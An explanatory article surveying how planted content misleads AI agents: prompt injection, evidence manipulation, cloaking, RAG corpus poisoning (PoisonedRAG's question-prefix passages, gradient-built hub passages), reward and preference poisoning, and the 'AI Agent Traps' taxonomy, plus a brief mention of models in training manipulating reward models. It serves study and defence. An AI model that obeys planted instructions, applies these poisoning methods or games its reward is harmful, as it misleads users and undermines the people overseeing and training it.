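# How planted lures and decoy signals mislead AI agents in open environments

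## What does it mean for an AI agent to follow a signal, and what is a lure?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes several steps towards a goal and chooses each step based on what it has seen so far. Many agents work on the open web, where they search, read and compare before they answer a question, write a report or place an order. They can't tell directly which page is true or which shop is honest, so they follow signals, which are scores or cues that stand in for what they are looking for, such as a page's place in the search results or the number of sources that agree. The web is an open environment, meaning that people outside the operator's control can add to it. Some of these people publish lures, which are content that does well on those signals and is meant to draw agents where the publisher wants them.

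In a test of online shopping advice, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands, as Landymore reported in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026). Risky shops, such as sites that impersonated a real retailer or sold knock-offs, appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. The chatbots recommended the risky shop in 57% of these answers and warned against it in 9%.

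### The agent's loop

Those figures don't show at which step the shops entered the process. There are several possibilities, which a hypothetical request can illustrate. Somebody asks an agent where to buy a certain brand of boots in Portugal.

The agent first plans by splitting the request into smaller questions, such as whether the brand has a Portuguese site and who else stocks it. The signal here is apparent relevance to the request. It then sends a query to a search engine, which ranks pages by its own score, typically based on how well the text matches the query and how popular the page is. The agent opens a few results, chosen by rank, title and snippet, and picks out whatever seems to bear on the task, which can include sentences phrased as instructions. Next it weighs what it has found. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), most current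 systems leave this to the language model, which relies on its own impressions of authority, consistency and timeliness. Finally, the agent names a shop or buys the boots there.

Luo and colleagues separate fetching from believing in their version of the loop, because an agent can fail at either one. They also point out that planning depends on data. What the agent has read determines what it searches for next, so a planted page opened early can skew everything the agent does afterward.

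Agents that click and type work in a tighter loop. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests such agents on copies of sites such as Amazon and LinkedIn. The agent receives an observation of the page and returns a browser action, which changes the page and produces the next observation. For these agents, the signals are labels, buttons and messages. Members of the public write some of that material in reviews, comments and profiles, and the site's owner may add dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they did not intend.

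The simplest related design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a collection once and adds them to a language model's input, and the model answers from them. For example, a shop's help bot might look up the returns policy before it replies. Many RAG systems find passages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings, so "waterproof boots" is close to "shoes for rain" even though the phrases share no words. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Deep-research agents, at the other end of the scale, run tens to hundreds of searches in several rounds and write a long report with citations.

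### Is this gradient-following?

An agent with ten search results in front of it has options x₁ to x₁₀, each with a score s(x). It moves towards a high s(x), while its user wants a high value v(x). A lure is an option for which somebody has raised s without raising v. People sometimes say such an agent is "following a gradient", but this is mostly loose usage, because the agent doesn't compute a gradient. The gradient of a score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each number that can change, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

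Training uses literal gradients, as a learning algorithm shifts a model's internal weights in the direction that increases expected reward. Some attackers also compute gradients, using access to a model's internals to work out which change of wording would raise a text's score. Researchers have tested ranking attacks of this type alongside black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only try a text and look at the result. Luo and colleagues think the black-box setting is the realistic one for research agents, because someone who plants a web page usually knows neither the user's queries nor the model that will read it.

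### Ways of planting content

Search engine optimization (SEO) means shaping web content so that search engines rank it higher. A shop that puts "waterproof boots Portugal" in its page title is doing SEO. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping content so that AI-written answers use, cite or recommend it. The same shop might add a comparison table that a model can easily quote. Neither practice is dishonest in itself. The 2024 paper that formalized GEO reported gains in visibility of up to 40%.

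Two other techniques are harder to justify. Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that an AI system will read, in the hope that it obeys them. For example, a customer review might include an instruction for AI readers to rank one shop first. Evidence manipulation plants claims, sources or criteria without any instructions. This can take little effort. Landymore recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, a claim he had made up. A subtler approach might be to invent a quality standard that only one product meets. A filter that looks for commands will miss false claims like these because they contain no commands.

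### Where promotion ends and luring begins

A shop that describes its boots accurately, in the words buyers type, also wants to score well. This is honest promotion, and an agent that follows it loses nothing because the score matches the merit. A page can also mislead an agent by accident, as when a price list is outdated or a true passage is beside the point. Such distractors can do real damage. Luo and colleagues cite a study, *Lazy Grounding*, in which entirely true but distracting evidence lowered the accuracy of search agents by 5.9 percentage points on average. They list it among the attacks because an attacker could supply such evidence on purpose.

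A lure is content that someone plants deliberately and that an agent scores higher than it deserves. Intent is rarely visible in the text, so the same paragraph could be a lure on one site and an honest mistake on another. The harm to the user is the same in both cases, but the law may treat them differently. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *AI Agent Traps* (2026) that policy should distinguish active traps from "passive adversarial examples", meaning content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations.

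People have disagreed for over twenty years about what counts as "undeserved." In 2004, researchers at Stanford defined web spam as deliberate action meant to win a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance" given its true value, and they included every action that boosts a page's ranking without improving the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004), written for SEO professionals, asked whether putting a keyword in a page title now counted as spam. WordStream (2010), a marketing blog, observed that this definition makes everyone who works in SEO a spammer. Most SEO practitioners preferred a narrower definition that covers only raising a page's relevance for queries unrelated to its topic.

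Neither test fits agents well, because the broad one catches a tidy page title and the narrow one misses a fake boot shop, which is on topic when somebody asks about boots. Google's policy is closer to the broad test. It counts as spam any technique that deceives users or manipulates its search systems into featuring content prominently, and it now covers attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in Search. PPC Land (2026) dates that addition to May 15, 2026 and notes that it introduces no new rules. Even so, Search Engine Roundtable remarked that the usual tips for getting a brand into Google's AI answers might now be against policy. Much everyday GEO falls in this gray area, so a count of lures on the web will depend on which practices the person counting includes.

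### From web spam to AI search

Early search engines ranked a page by its words and the links pointing to it, and website owners learned to fake both. They repeated popular terms where no visitor would look and built rings of sites that linked to one another. *Adversarial Information Retrieval* traces the difficulty to economics, since new content costs next to nothing and there is no central authority on which to base trust. By 2011 researchers were studying search poisoning and cloaking, in which a server shows one page to a search engine's crawler and a different one to people. Luo and colleagues observe that cloaking would suit an attack on research agents because their requests are recognizable. A person who later checked the citation in an agent's report would see a clean page.

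A search engine can only rank a page, but a language model that reads the page may also follow instructions planted in it. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) credits Greshake and colleagues with first demonstrating, in 2023, that instructions planted in retrieved data could override the developer's instructions to the model. The GEO paper came a year later. Google launched its Deep Research product in 2024, and OpenAI followed in 2025. With ordinary search, a person at least glanced at a page before trusting it, but tools like these visit hundreds of pages within minutes, most of which the user will never open.

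### Two rates that are easy to confuse

To do harm, planted content must reach the agent and then influence what it does or says. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which the content reaches the agent. If a doctored forum comment turns up in 60 of 100 research runs, the exposure rate is 60%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does or says what the attacker wanted. If the agent recommends the attacker's product in 30 of the same 100 runs, the attack success rate is 30%.

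The WARP study (Luo and colleagues) reported both stages. It changed about 13 words on a single forum or question-and-answer page that research agents already fetched often. In simulated runs of three open-source systems, the agents retrieved the page 57% to 76% of the time and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, about two thirds of the runs that fetched the page cited it.

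Many experiments skip the first stage. In Evtimov and colleagues' benchmark, the test program sends the agent straight to the doctored page, so the results don't show how often an agent would have come across it. Definitions of success also vary. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) uses a "drift rate", the share of wrong verdicts among the cases where the agent commits to one. An agent that declines to answer 90 questions out of 100 and gets five of the other ten wrong has a drift rate of 50%, though it has misled its user only five times. Luo and colleagues add that success rates from different studies are not comparable unless each study states what its attacker knew and could do.

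### The six classes of "AI Agent Traps"

Franklin and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to classify these attacks. They define agent traps as content elements in a web page or other digital resource, engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent, and sort the traps by the part of the agent each one targets.

| Class | Target | Examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Text that the page's code hides from people but not from agents; a server that recognizes agents and sends them a different page |
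| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Authoritative-sounding phrases that tilt a summary; a phishing attempt that poses as a security exercise |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document collection; a harmless-looking memory entry that does its damage in a later session |
| Behavioral control | Action | A web page with text that overrides the model's safety training; an email that makes an assistant send out private data |
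| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fabricated financial report that sets off a chain of sales among trading agents; fake identities that sway a group decision |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Output that wears a reviewer down until he approves everything; a summary that repeats ransomware commands as a "fix" |

The scheme's classes don't match the division between instructions and evidence. Behavioral control uses explicit commands, semantic manipulation mostly doesn't, and the cognitive-state class can include both. The scheme also has no separate class for search rank, which is a gap for anyone studying lures, because a lure often has to appear in search results before it can affect an agent.

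There is much more evidence for some classes of trap than for others. Franklin and colleagues describe content injection and behavioral control as better understood, and systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a more theoretical attack surface. Franklin made a stronger claim on X, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper's wording is safer to rely on, because it describes one of the systemic traps, a payload split into fragments across several sources, as "currently more hypothetical".

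The success rates in *AI Agent Traps* come from other people's experiments, and two of them have been misreported. The best known is that simple injections partially commandeer agents in up to 86% of scenarios. Franklin and colleagues cite it in their passage on hidden text, and DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper wrongly presents it as a result about hidden injections in HTML. Evtimov and colleagues put their injections in visible posts and issues on copies of Reddit and GitLab, where any user could have written them. The 86% is for one model, OpenAI's o1, and counts the runs in which the agent began to follow the injected instruction. It reached the attacker's goal in 16.7%. GPT-4o started in 22.6% of runs and finished in 1.2%; Claude Sonnet 3.7 started in half and finished in 3.6%. For text hidden in a page's code, the paper cites Verma and Yadav (2025), who altered a model's summaries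 of web pages in 15% to 29% of cases.

The 86% figure is also old. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to agents that were not yet capable enough to finish the attacker's task, which is little reassurance now that agents finish much longer tasks. But models have also become better at ignoring injections, so much so that *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a sandbox for browser agents, describes the benchmark's fixed attacks as too weak to test a defense. *It's a TRAP!* tested six models on a newer set of attacks and found that the attacks succeeded in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Those models are also well behind the leading ones of December 2026.

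The other figure is 58% to 90%, which The Decoder gives for attacks that trick an agent into launching a poisoned sub-agent. Franklin and colleagues took it from *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), by Triedman and colleagues. That paper studied slightly different attacks, in which malicious content made the coordinating agent route work through agents the user had never meant to involve, and so run the attacker's code. *AI Agent Traps* gives no measured rate for attacks that launch new, poisoned sub-agents.

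## Why does choosing the highest-scoring option favor planted content?

An agent that takes the highest-scoring option will, on average, get something worse than its score indicates, even if nobody has planted anything. Every score contains some error, and the top option is the one most likely to have a score inflated by error. A lure exploits the same selection effect, but someone has inflated its score deliberately.

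### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how this problem arises in decision analysis without any deception. A firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a firm that takes it at face value should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options the figure is 1.54, and with 30 it is around 2, according to the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

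Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short general proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The option the firm picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. The pick's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the pick's error averages zero or more. The proof does not require a normal distribution.

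The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the firm picks the best one 73% of the time and its expected disappointment falls to 0.54. The original paper gave the expected disappointment as 0.22, and Ben-Haim's notes still repeat that figure, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader found a mistake in their simulation.

The firm may still have chosen well. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are worth, which pulls the high estimates down. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, they shrink in proportion and their order stays the same.

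The order of the options can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The labels on the other nine range from 36 to 60 and can be off by almost 20 in either direction. The box marked 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins.

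### When somebody else picks the error

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divided it into four mechanisms. One of them, regressional Goodhart, is close to the optimizer's curse. A score s equals the true value v plus x, which is everything else that affects the score. Choosing an option with a high s tends to get you a high v but also a high x, and this happens with any inexact measure.

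In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own goal knows which score the chooser uses and acts on that knowledge, so the leftover x is no longer due to chance. A shop with poor boots can put all its effort into x, while an honest shop spends part of its effort on the boots. Stuffing keywords into a page earns the dishonest shop money only because agents choose pages that contain them.

Planted content removes the reassuring part of the optimizer's curse, which is that the highest-scoring option is still the best bet when error is only random. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post that first proposed the four mechanisms, Garrabrant (2017) advised people facing only random error to keep choosing the highest score for this reason. He had much less to offer against an adversary, mainly the suggestion to keep the measure secret, which might work against opponents of limited ability. Secrecy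 offers little protection on the web, because anyone can publish a page, see whether agents pick it up, and revise it.

### How high does a lure have to score?

Suppose an agent compares N honest pages with one lure and takes whichever scores highest. The honest scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lure is worthless, but its planter has raised its score to s.

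One honest page scores below s with probability Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The lure wins only if every honest page scores below s. Because the scores are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(lure wins) = Φ(s)^N

For s = 2.5, Φ(s) is about 0.9938 and Φ(s)^20 is about 0.88, so the worthless page outscores 20 honest ones about 88% of the time. The score that wins half the time satisfies Φ(s)^N = 0.5, or Φ(s) = 0.5^(1/N).

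| Honest pages (N) | Chance that a lure scoring 2.5 wins | Score a lure needs to win half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 1.82 |
| 100 | 54% | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 3.20 |

Looking at more honest pages helps a great deal against a lure whose score is fixed at 2.5, but much less against a planter who can adjust the lure. Going from 20 pages to 1,000 takes fifty times the reading and raises the score a lure must beat by about 1.4 standard deviations. A million pages would raise it only to about 4.83.

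How much this should reassure the agent's user depends on how hard it is for a planter to raise a page's score. Only about one honest page in 1,400 scores above 3.20, so an honest shop would have to be exceptional to score that high. But a planter who has found a feature the scorer overrates may just need to use more of it.

The example also shows that ordinary Bayesian shrinkage isn't enough, because shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves the lure in first place. The agent would need a prior that allows for planted pages. Suppose each search returns 20 honest pages, and half of searches also return one lure that scores above 2.5. The average search then contains 0.5 lures and 0.12 honest pages above that score. About four in five pages scoring that high are therefore lures, which makes a very high score a reason for suspicion.

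The model assumes that the exposure rate is 100% and that the planter can set s exactly, although the same page will score differently for different queries. It also omits comparison between results. Real agents usually open several, which gives them a chance to notice that a page is worthless but also gives the planter a reason to plant more than one.

Assuming that honest pages' scores are independent is also generous, because honest pages often copy from the same source. Smith and Winkler give an example with two options of equal value, each equally likely to get a high or a low estimate. At least one estimate is high 75% of the time if the estimates are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always match. Honest pages whose scores rise and fall together are therefore less likely to include a very high score, so a planted page can win with a lower one.

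This argument also assumes that honest scores follow a normal curve. With heavier tails, extreme honest scores would be more common, and the score that planted content must beat would rise faster. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the effect of pushing a measure further depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal. Pushing further can be merely useless (the weak Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong one), and long tails make harm more likely.

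### Poisoned rewards

So far we have assumed that the scores stay fixed while the agent chooses. Some systems learn their scores from experience, and someone planting content can manipulate that experience to change the scores.

The standard model is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A learner has K options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In each of T rounds, it pulls one arm and sees a reward drawn from that arm's distribution. It must divide its rounds between exploring arms it knows little about and exploiting the one that looks best. Its regret is the reward it misses compared with always pulling the best arm. A site that learns from clicks which boots to show first faces a bandit problem.

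Two popular methods keep regret to roughly the logarithm of T. ε-greedy usually pulls the arm with the best average so far, but explores at random with a small probability, which can shrink over time. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds an optimistic bonus to each arm's average, larger for arms it has seldom pulled, and pulls the arm with the highest total.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, put an attacker between the world and the learner. The attacker sees each pull and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The aim is to make the learner pull a chosen inferior arm in almost every round, and the cost is the total size of the changes. The attack goes like this:

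- When the learner pulls the target arm, the attacker does nothing.
- When it pulls any other arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring that arm's average safely below the target's.

The learner soon concludes that the target is best and pulls the others only to explore. The attacker has to alter rewards only on those exploratory pulls, which become rare, so the total change to the rewards grows with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it. Making the target look better instead would require a far larger total change, because the attacker would have to raise the reward in nearly every round.

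In a simulation with two arms and 10,000 rounds, an ε-greedy learner pulled the inferior arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. Against UCB, the attacker got the arm it wanted pulled in all but two of ten million rounds. The attacker didn't need to know the arms' true averages, but it did need to be able to change any reward by any amount. That is a strong requirement, since someone promoting a restaurant can't rewrite what real customers said about its rivals.

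Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, dropped that assumption. Their attacker can only add fake records, such as one-star reviews from invented customers, with ratings in the normal range. For each rival, the attacker waits until the learner has tried it a certain number of times, then adds enough minimum ratings to push its average below the target's. UCB then avoids that rival for a time that grows exponentially with the number of records it has on the rival. As T grows, the number of fakes needed shrinks to a negligible share of the rounds, even if the attacker can only add small batches at intervals. The main guarantee requires the lowest possible rating to be well below the target's average, because otherwise fake reviews couldn't make the rivals look worse than the target.

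Not every learning problem is this easy to poison. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, studied linear Markov decision processes, in which a learner takes several steps in a row and rewards are a weighted sum of known features. They found that an attack can succeed with little tampering exactly when some set of false rewards leaves the target behavior's own rewards untouched and still makes each of its actions strictly better than every alternative. If no such set exists, the amount of tampering has to grow in proportion to T, even against a learner with no special defenses.

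In a linear model of an environment, if the target's features are the exact average of two rivals' features, its reward is always the average of theirs, so it can never exceed both. This may not hold in the environment itself.

### What a robust learner can promise

Defenses against corrupted rewards began to appear in the same year as Jun and colleagues' attack. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) was motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. It measures an attack by its total corruption C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward in that round.

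Standard methods are fragile because they base important decisions on early results. Active arm elimination, for example, tries all the arms in turn and permanently drops any that look clearly worse than another. An attacker can get the best arm dropped by corrupting the first few rounds, on the order of log T.

Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm runs several copies of this procedure in parallel. The fastest copy gets most of the rounds and tolerates no corruption. Each slower copy gets a smaller random share of the rounds and so, on average, a smaller share of the corruption. When a slow copy eliminates an arm, the faster ones must drop it too, which limits the damage from a fast copy that the attacker has fooled. The expected regret against any fixed arm is at most on the order of

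Σ [(K·C + log T) / Δ(a)] · log(KT)

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δ(a) is the gap between arm a's average reward and the best arm's. The learner doesn't need to know C in advance.

With no corruption, this protection makes the regret bound worse than UCB's by a logarithmic factor. With corruption, regret grows in proportion to C, and Lykouris and colleagues proved that a learner with the best possible guarantee in the clean case can't avoid this growth. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved the method, and later work, including *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025), has extended the approach to other settings.

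Still, this is an improvement, because an attacker with a logarithmic budget can waste only a tiny share of a robust learner's rounds and needs a budget nearly proportional to T to capture most of them. The result does not directly apply to Jun and colleagues' attacker, who sees which arm the learner has pulled before changing the reward, because the attacker in Lykouris and colleagues' model must commit beforehand, knowing only the probabilities. A bound that grows with C is also of little use to a new shop with five honest reviews and fifty fake ones.

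### A lure that nobody planted

Some learners generate part of their reward themselves. A curiosity-driven agent gets a bonus for reaching situations that it predicted badly, on the theory that surprise means there is something to learn. This bonus can lead it through a maze where the outside reward is too far away to guide it. But if the maze contains a television that shows random pictures, the agent can never predict the next picture, so it can keep getting the bonus indefinitely by watching.

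*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this thought experiment, known as the noisy-TV problem, in a simulated maze. Adding the television drastically slowed learning, although the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs. One of the two versions tested measured surprise using only features meant to capture what the agent can affect. This should exclude a television the agent can't control, but as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, it fails when the agent can change the picture with a remote control.

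The television attracts the agent because its noise scores high on surprise, even though the agent can learn nothing from it. Nobody designed it as a lure, so the gap between score and value can mislead an agent without an adversary. The oldest remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent for a fall in prediction error rather than for the error itself. Noise then brings no reward because the agent never gets better at predicting it.

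*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested a recent version of the idea on sequences of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random. The bonus was similar for both kinds from the start and disappeared after about 150 steps. With an older noise-resistant method, the bonus took about 400 steps to disappear and favored the random sequences for part of that time.

A planter can also fake progress. *LoopTrap* (2026) tested attacks that use planted text to keep language-model agents from treating a task as finished, for instance by suggesting that there is more to do or praising them for continuing. The attacks involve no training, and the "reward" is only text. On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps. Open-ended work such as scientific research was more vulnerable because it is hard to tell when it is complete.

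### Feedback that trains language models

Most language-model agents don't update their weights while they browse, so a poisoned reward has to reach them through training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes one route, in which someone can use feedback on a model's answers to plant knowledge in it for all of its users. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies a related target, the stored human preferences between answers that a model learns from in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As with fake reviews, the attacker supplies judgments and leaves the learning algorithm alone, but the result ends up in a model that many people use.

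The model in training can also become the adversary. RLHF often uses a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimizes too hard against a reward model. It warned that its findings might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models it tested were too weak to do.

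In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) studied commercial services that train a customer's agent by reinforcement learning. The customer provides the environment and the reward function, so a malicious customer doesn't need to ration small changes to individual rewards, as Jun and colleagues' attacker does. For as little as $20, a harmful reward function completely undid the safety training of a language model such as Inkling. This threat differs from a lure on the open web because the attacker has to order the training. Huang and colleagues' defense probes the customer's reward function. In their experiments, it largely kept the model from learning from harmful rewards while still letting it learn from benign ones.

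## How does planted content get retrieved in the first place?

A lure only works if an agent reads it. When software searches a fixed collection by embedding, someone who can guess the question has a good chance of getting a planted passage read. Getting planted content read is harder on the open web, but adding a few words to a page that agents already read avoids much of the difficulty.

### Retrieval by embedding

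A RAG system computes the embedding of every passage in advance and stores the results in a database. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and retrieves the K passages with the highest scores. Many experiments use K = 5. The score is usually the cosine, which for a question q and a passage d is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The dot product q · d multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

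Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a question about where to buy waterproof boots has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5, and a list of shops that sell them has the embedding (5, 12), which has length 13. Their cosine similarity is (3×5 + 4×12) / (5×13) = 63/65, or about 0.97.

| Passage | Embedding | Cosine with the question | Rank before planting | Rank after planting |
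|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of stockists | (5, 12) | 0.97 | 1 | 2 |
| Customer review | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 2 | 3 |
| Warning about fake boot shops | (12, 5) | 0.86 | 3 | 4 |
| Lisbon weather report | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted recommendation of a fake shop | (8, 15) | 0.99 | – | 1 |

If the system retrieves three passages, the planted recommendation pushes out the warning about fake shops. The planter didn't need to alter the warning or even know about it. The planted passage also didn't need to rank first, since any score above 0.86 would have put it in the top three.

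### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer to a particular question, such as "Tim Cook" when somebody asks who runs OpenAI. They argued that a planted passage must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the passage to rank among the top K results for the question. The generation condition requires the language model to give the attacker's answer when it reads the passage. A passage can easily meet only one of these. For example, a bare copy of the question matches the question very well but contains no answer.

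The researchers built each passage from two parts. GPT-4 wrote about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, and the researchers checked that a model reading only those words would give that answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 tried again, rarely needing more than two or three attempts. To get the passage retrieved, they put the question in front of those words. They also tested a version that used the retriever's internals to optimize the opening words, but its success rates were not consistently higher.

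The experiments targeted 100 questions in each of three collections, which held between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages, and planted five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the simpler version of the attack produced the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Across all eight models tested, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

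Those models are now outdated, and the design also favored the attacker. The systems retrieved five passages, and on the Natural Questions collection, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model saw almost no legitimate evidence. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same method succeeded 58% of the time against LLaMA-2-7B with one planted passage instead of five. With five, it had succeeded 97% of the time.

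Passages that met only one condition mostly did worse. On Natural Questions, copies of the question took all five places but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. False claims without the question in front took 48% of the places and produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, another collection, these false claims took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A false claim about the right subject can therefore rank well without any special effort.

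### Passages that match many questions

PoisonedRAG needs new passages for every question. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, had already built passages that many different questions would retrieve. Their method is a form of discrete optimization, which means searching among separate options, in this case the tokens (words and word fragments) that make up a text. The procedure has four steps:

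1. Collect sample questions and sort them into groups with similar embeddings.
2. For each group, start with an ordinary passage.
3. Pick one token and use the embedding model's gradient to estimate which replacement would most increase the passage's average similarity to the group.
4. Make the replacement and repeat, for 5,000 steps in all.

The attack produces text that reads unnaturally. When it targeted an embedding model called Contriever, a single passage reached the top 20 results for 84% of the Natural Questions test queries, none of which the attacker had seen. Other models were much more resistant. On a version of Contriever further trained on search data, a single passage reached the top 20 for only 0.5% of queries, although planting 50 passages raised this to 81%. With 500 passages, the attack reached the top 20 for at least half of the queries on all five models tested.

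The attack's success depended far more on the retriever than on the subject of the questions. Fifty passages optimized on Natural Questions also reached the top 20 for 94% of questions about finance. But passages built for one model succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on closely related models and never on other families. They also had no effect on BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the query words they contain. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) cut the time needed to build each passage from four hours to 15 minutes, but found that the attack was weaker against more recent retrievers and did poorly when the attacker couldn't see the model's internals.

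Getting such a passage retrieved doesn't make it persuasive. When Zou and colleagues tried this method on Natural Questions, the passages filled 99% of the retrieval slots but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. Zhong and colleagues showed that the text could still include a chosen message by fixing a false sentence at the start of each passage and optimizing the rest. One such passage reached 12% of queries, and ten reached 60%.

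### Why some passages become hubs

One passage can be close to thousands of unrelated questions because of how distances behave in high-dimensional spaces. Most points in a space with few dimensions have a close neighbor, but with hundreds of dimensions, distances bunch together. In an example from *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions are mostly around 25, and none is below 20. When all points are about equally far away, a small advantage is enough to make one of them the nearest neighbor.

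Points near the middle of the data have such an advantage. If x and p are two points, both measured from the mean of the data, the squared distance between them is

‖x − p‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖p‖² − 2(x · p)

For a given x, the first term is the same for every p. The last term averages zero over all the points x, so it brings p closer to some and moves it farther from others. But a small ‖p‖² brings p closer to every x. A point slightly nearer the mean than the rest therefore becomes a neighbor of many others, and researchers call it a hub. According to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), this happens with many kinds of data, so an ordinary collection can contain hubs that nobody planted.

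A planter can build a much stronger hub by aiming at the average of a sample of questions. Let c be the average of the questions' embeddings after each is scaled to length 1. A passage with embedding p then has an average cosine of c · p / ‖p‖ with those questions, which is highest when p points in the same direction as c. Zhang, Suya and colleagues did this with images in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024). Using 100 sample captions and full knowledge of the embedding model, they slightly altered one image so that it ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. Images suit this attack better than text because a program can change pixels by tiny amounts but has to replace whole tokens in text.

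### The retrieval barrier

These attacks depend on knowing the agent's queries, which planters on the open web usually don't know. The agent writes the queries itself and changes them as it reads, so a document it retrieves once may not come up again, as Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Backdoor in the Loop*. A search company also ranks the results, using methods that outsiders can't inspect.

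Chang and colleagues measured part of this barrier by testing whether planted text would be retrieved, whereas most earlier studies had guaranteed that the model would read it. They used 11 standard collections with 100 ordinary questions for each, planted one passage per question, and checked whether it reached the top five results. A plain injected instruction never reached the top five.

This result makes sense because the instruction told the model to answer "Yes" and contained nothing about the subject of the question. The false claims in PoisonedRAG were on topic, and they took about half of the retrieval places on Natural Questions without any help. It is therefore probably easier to get content retrieved for evidence manipulation than for prompt injection.

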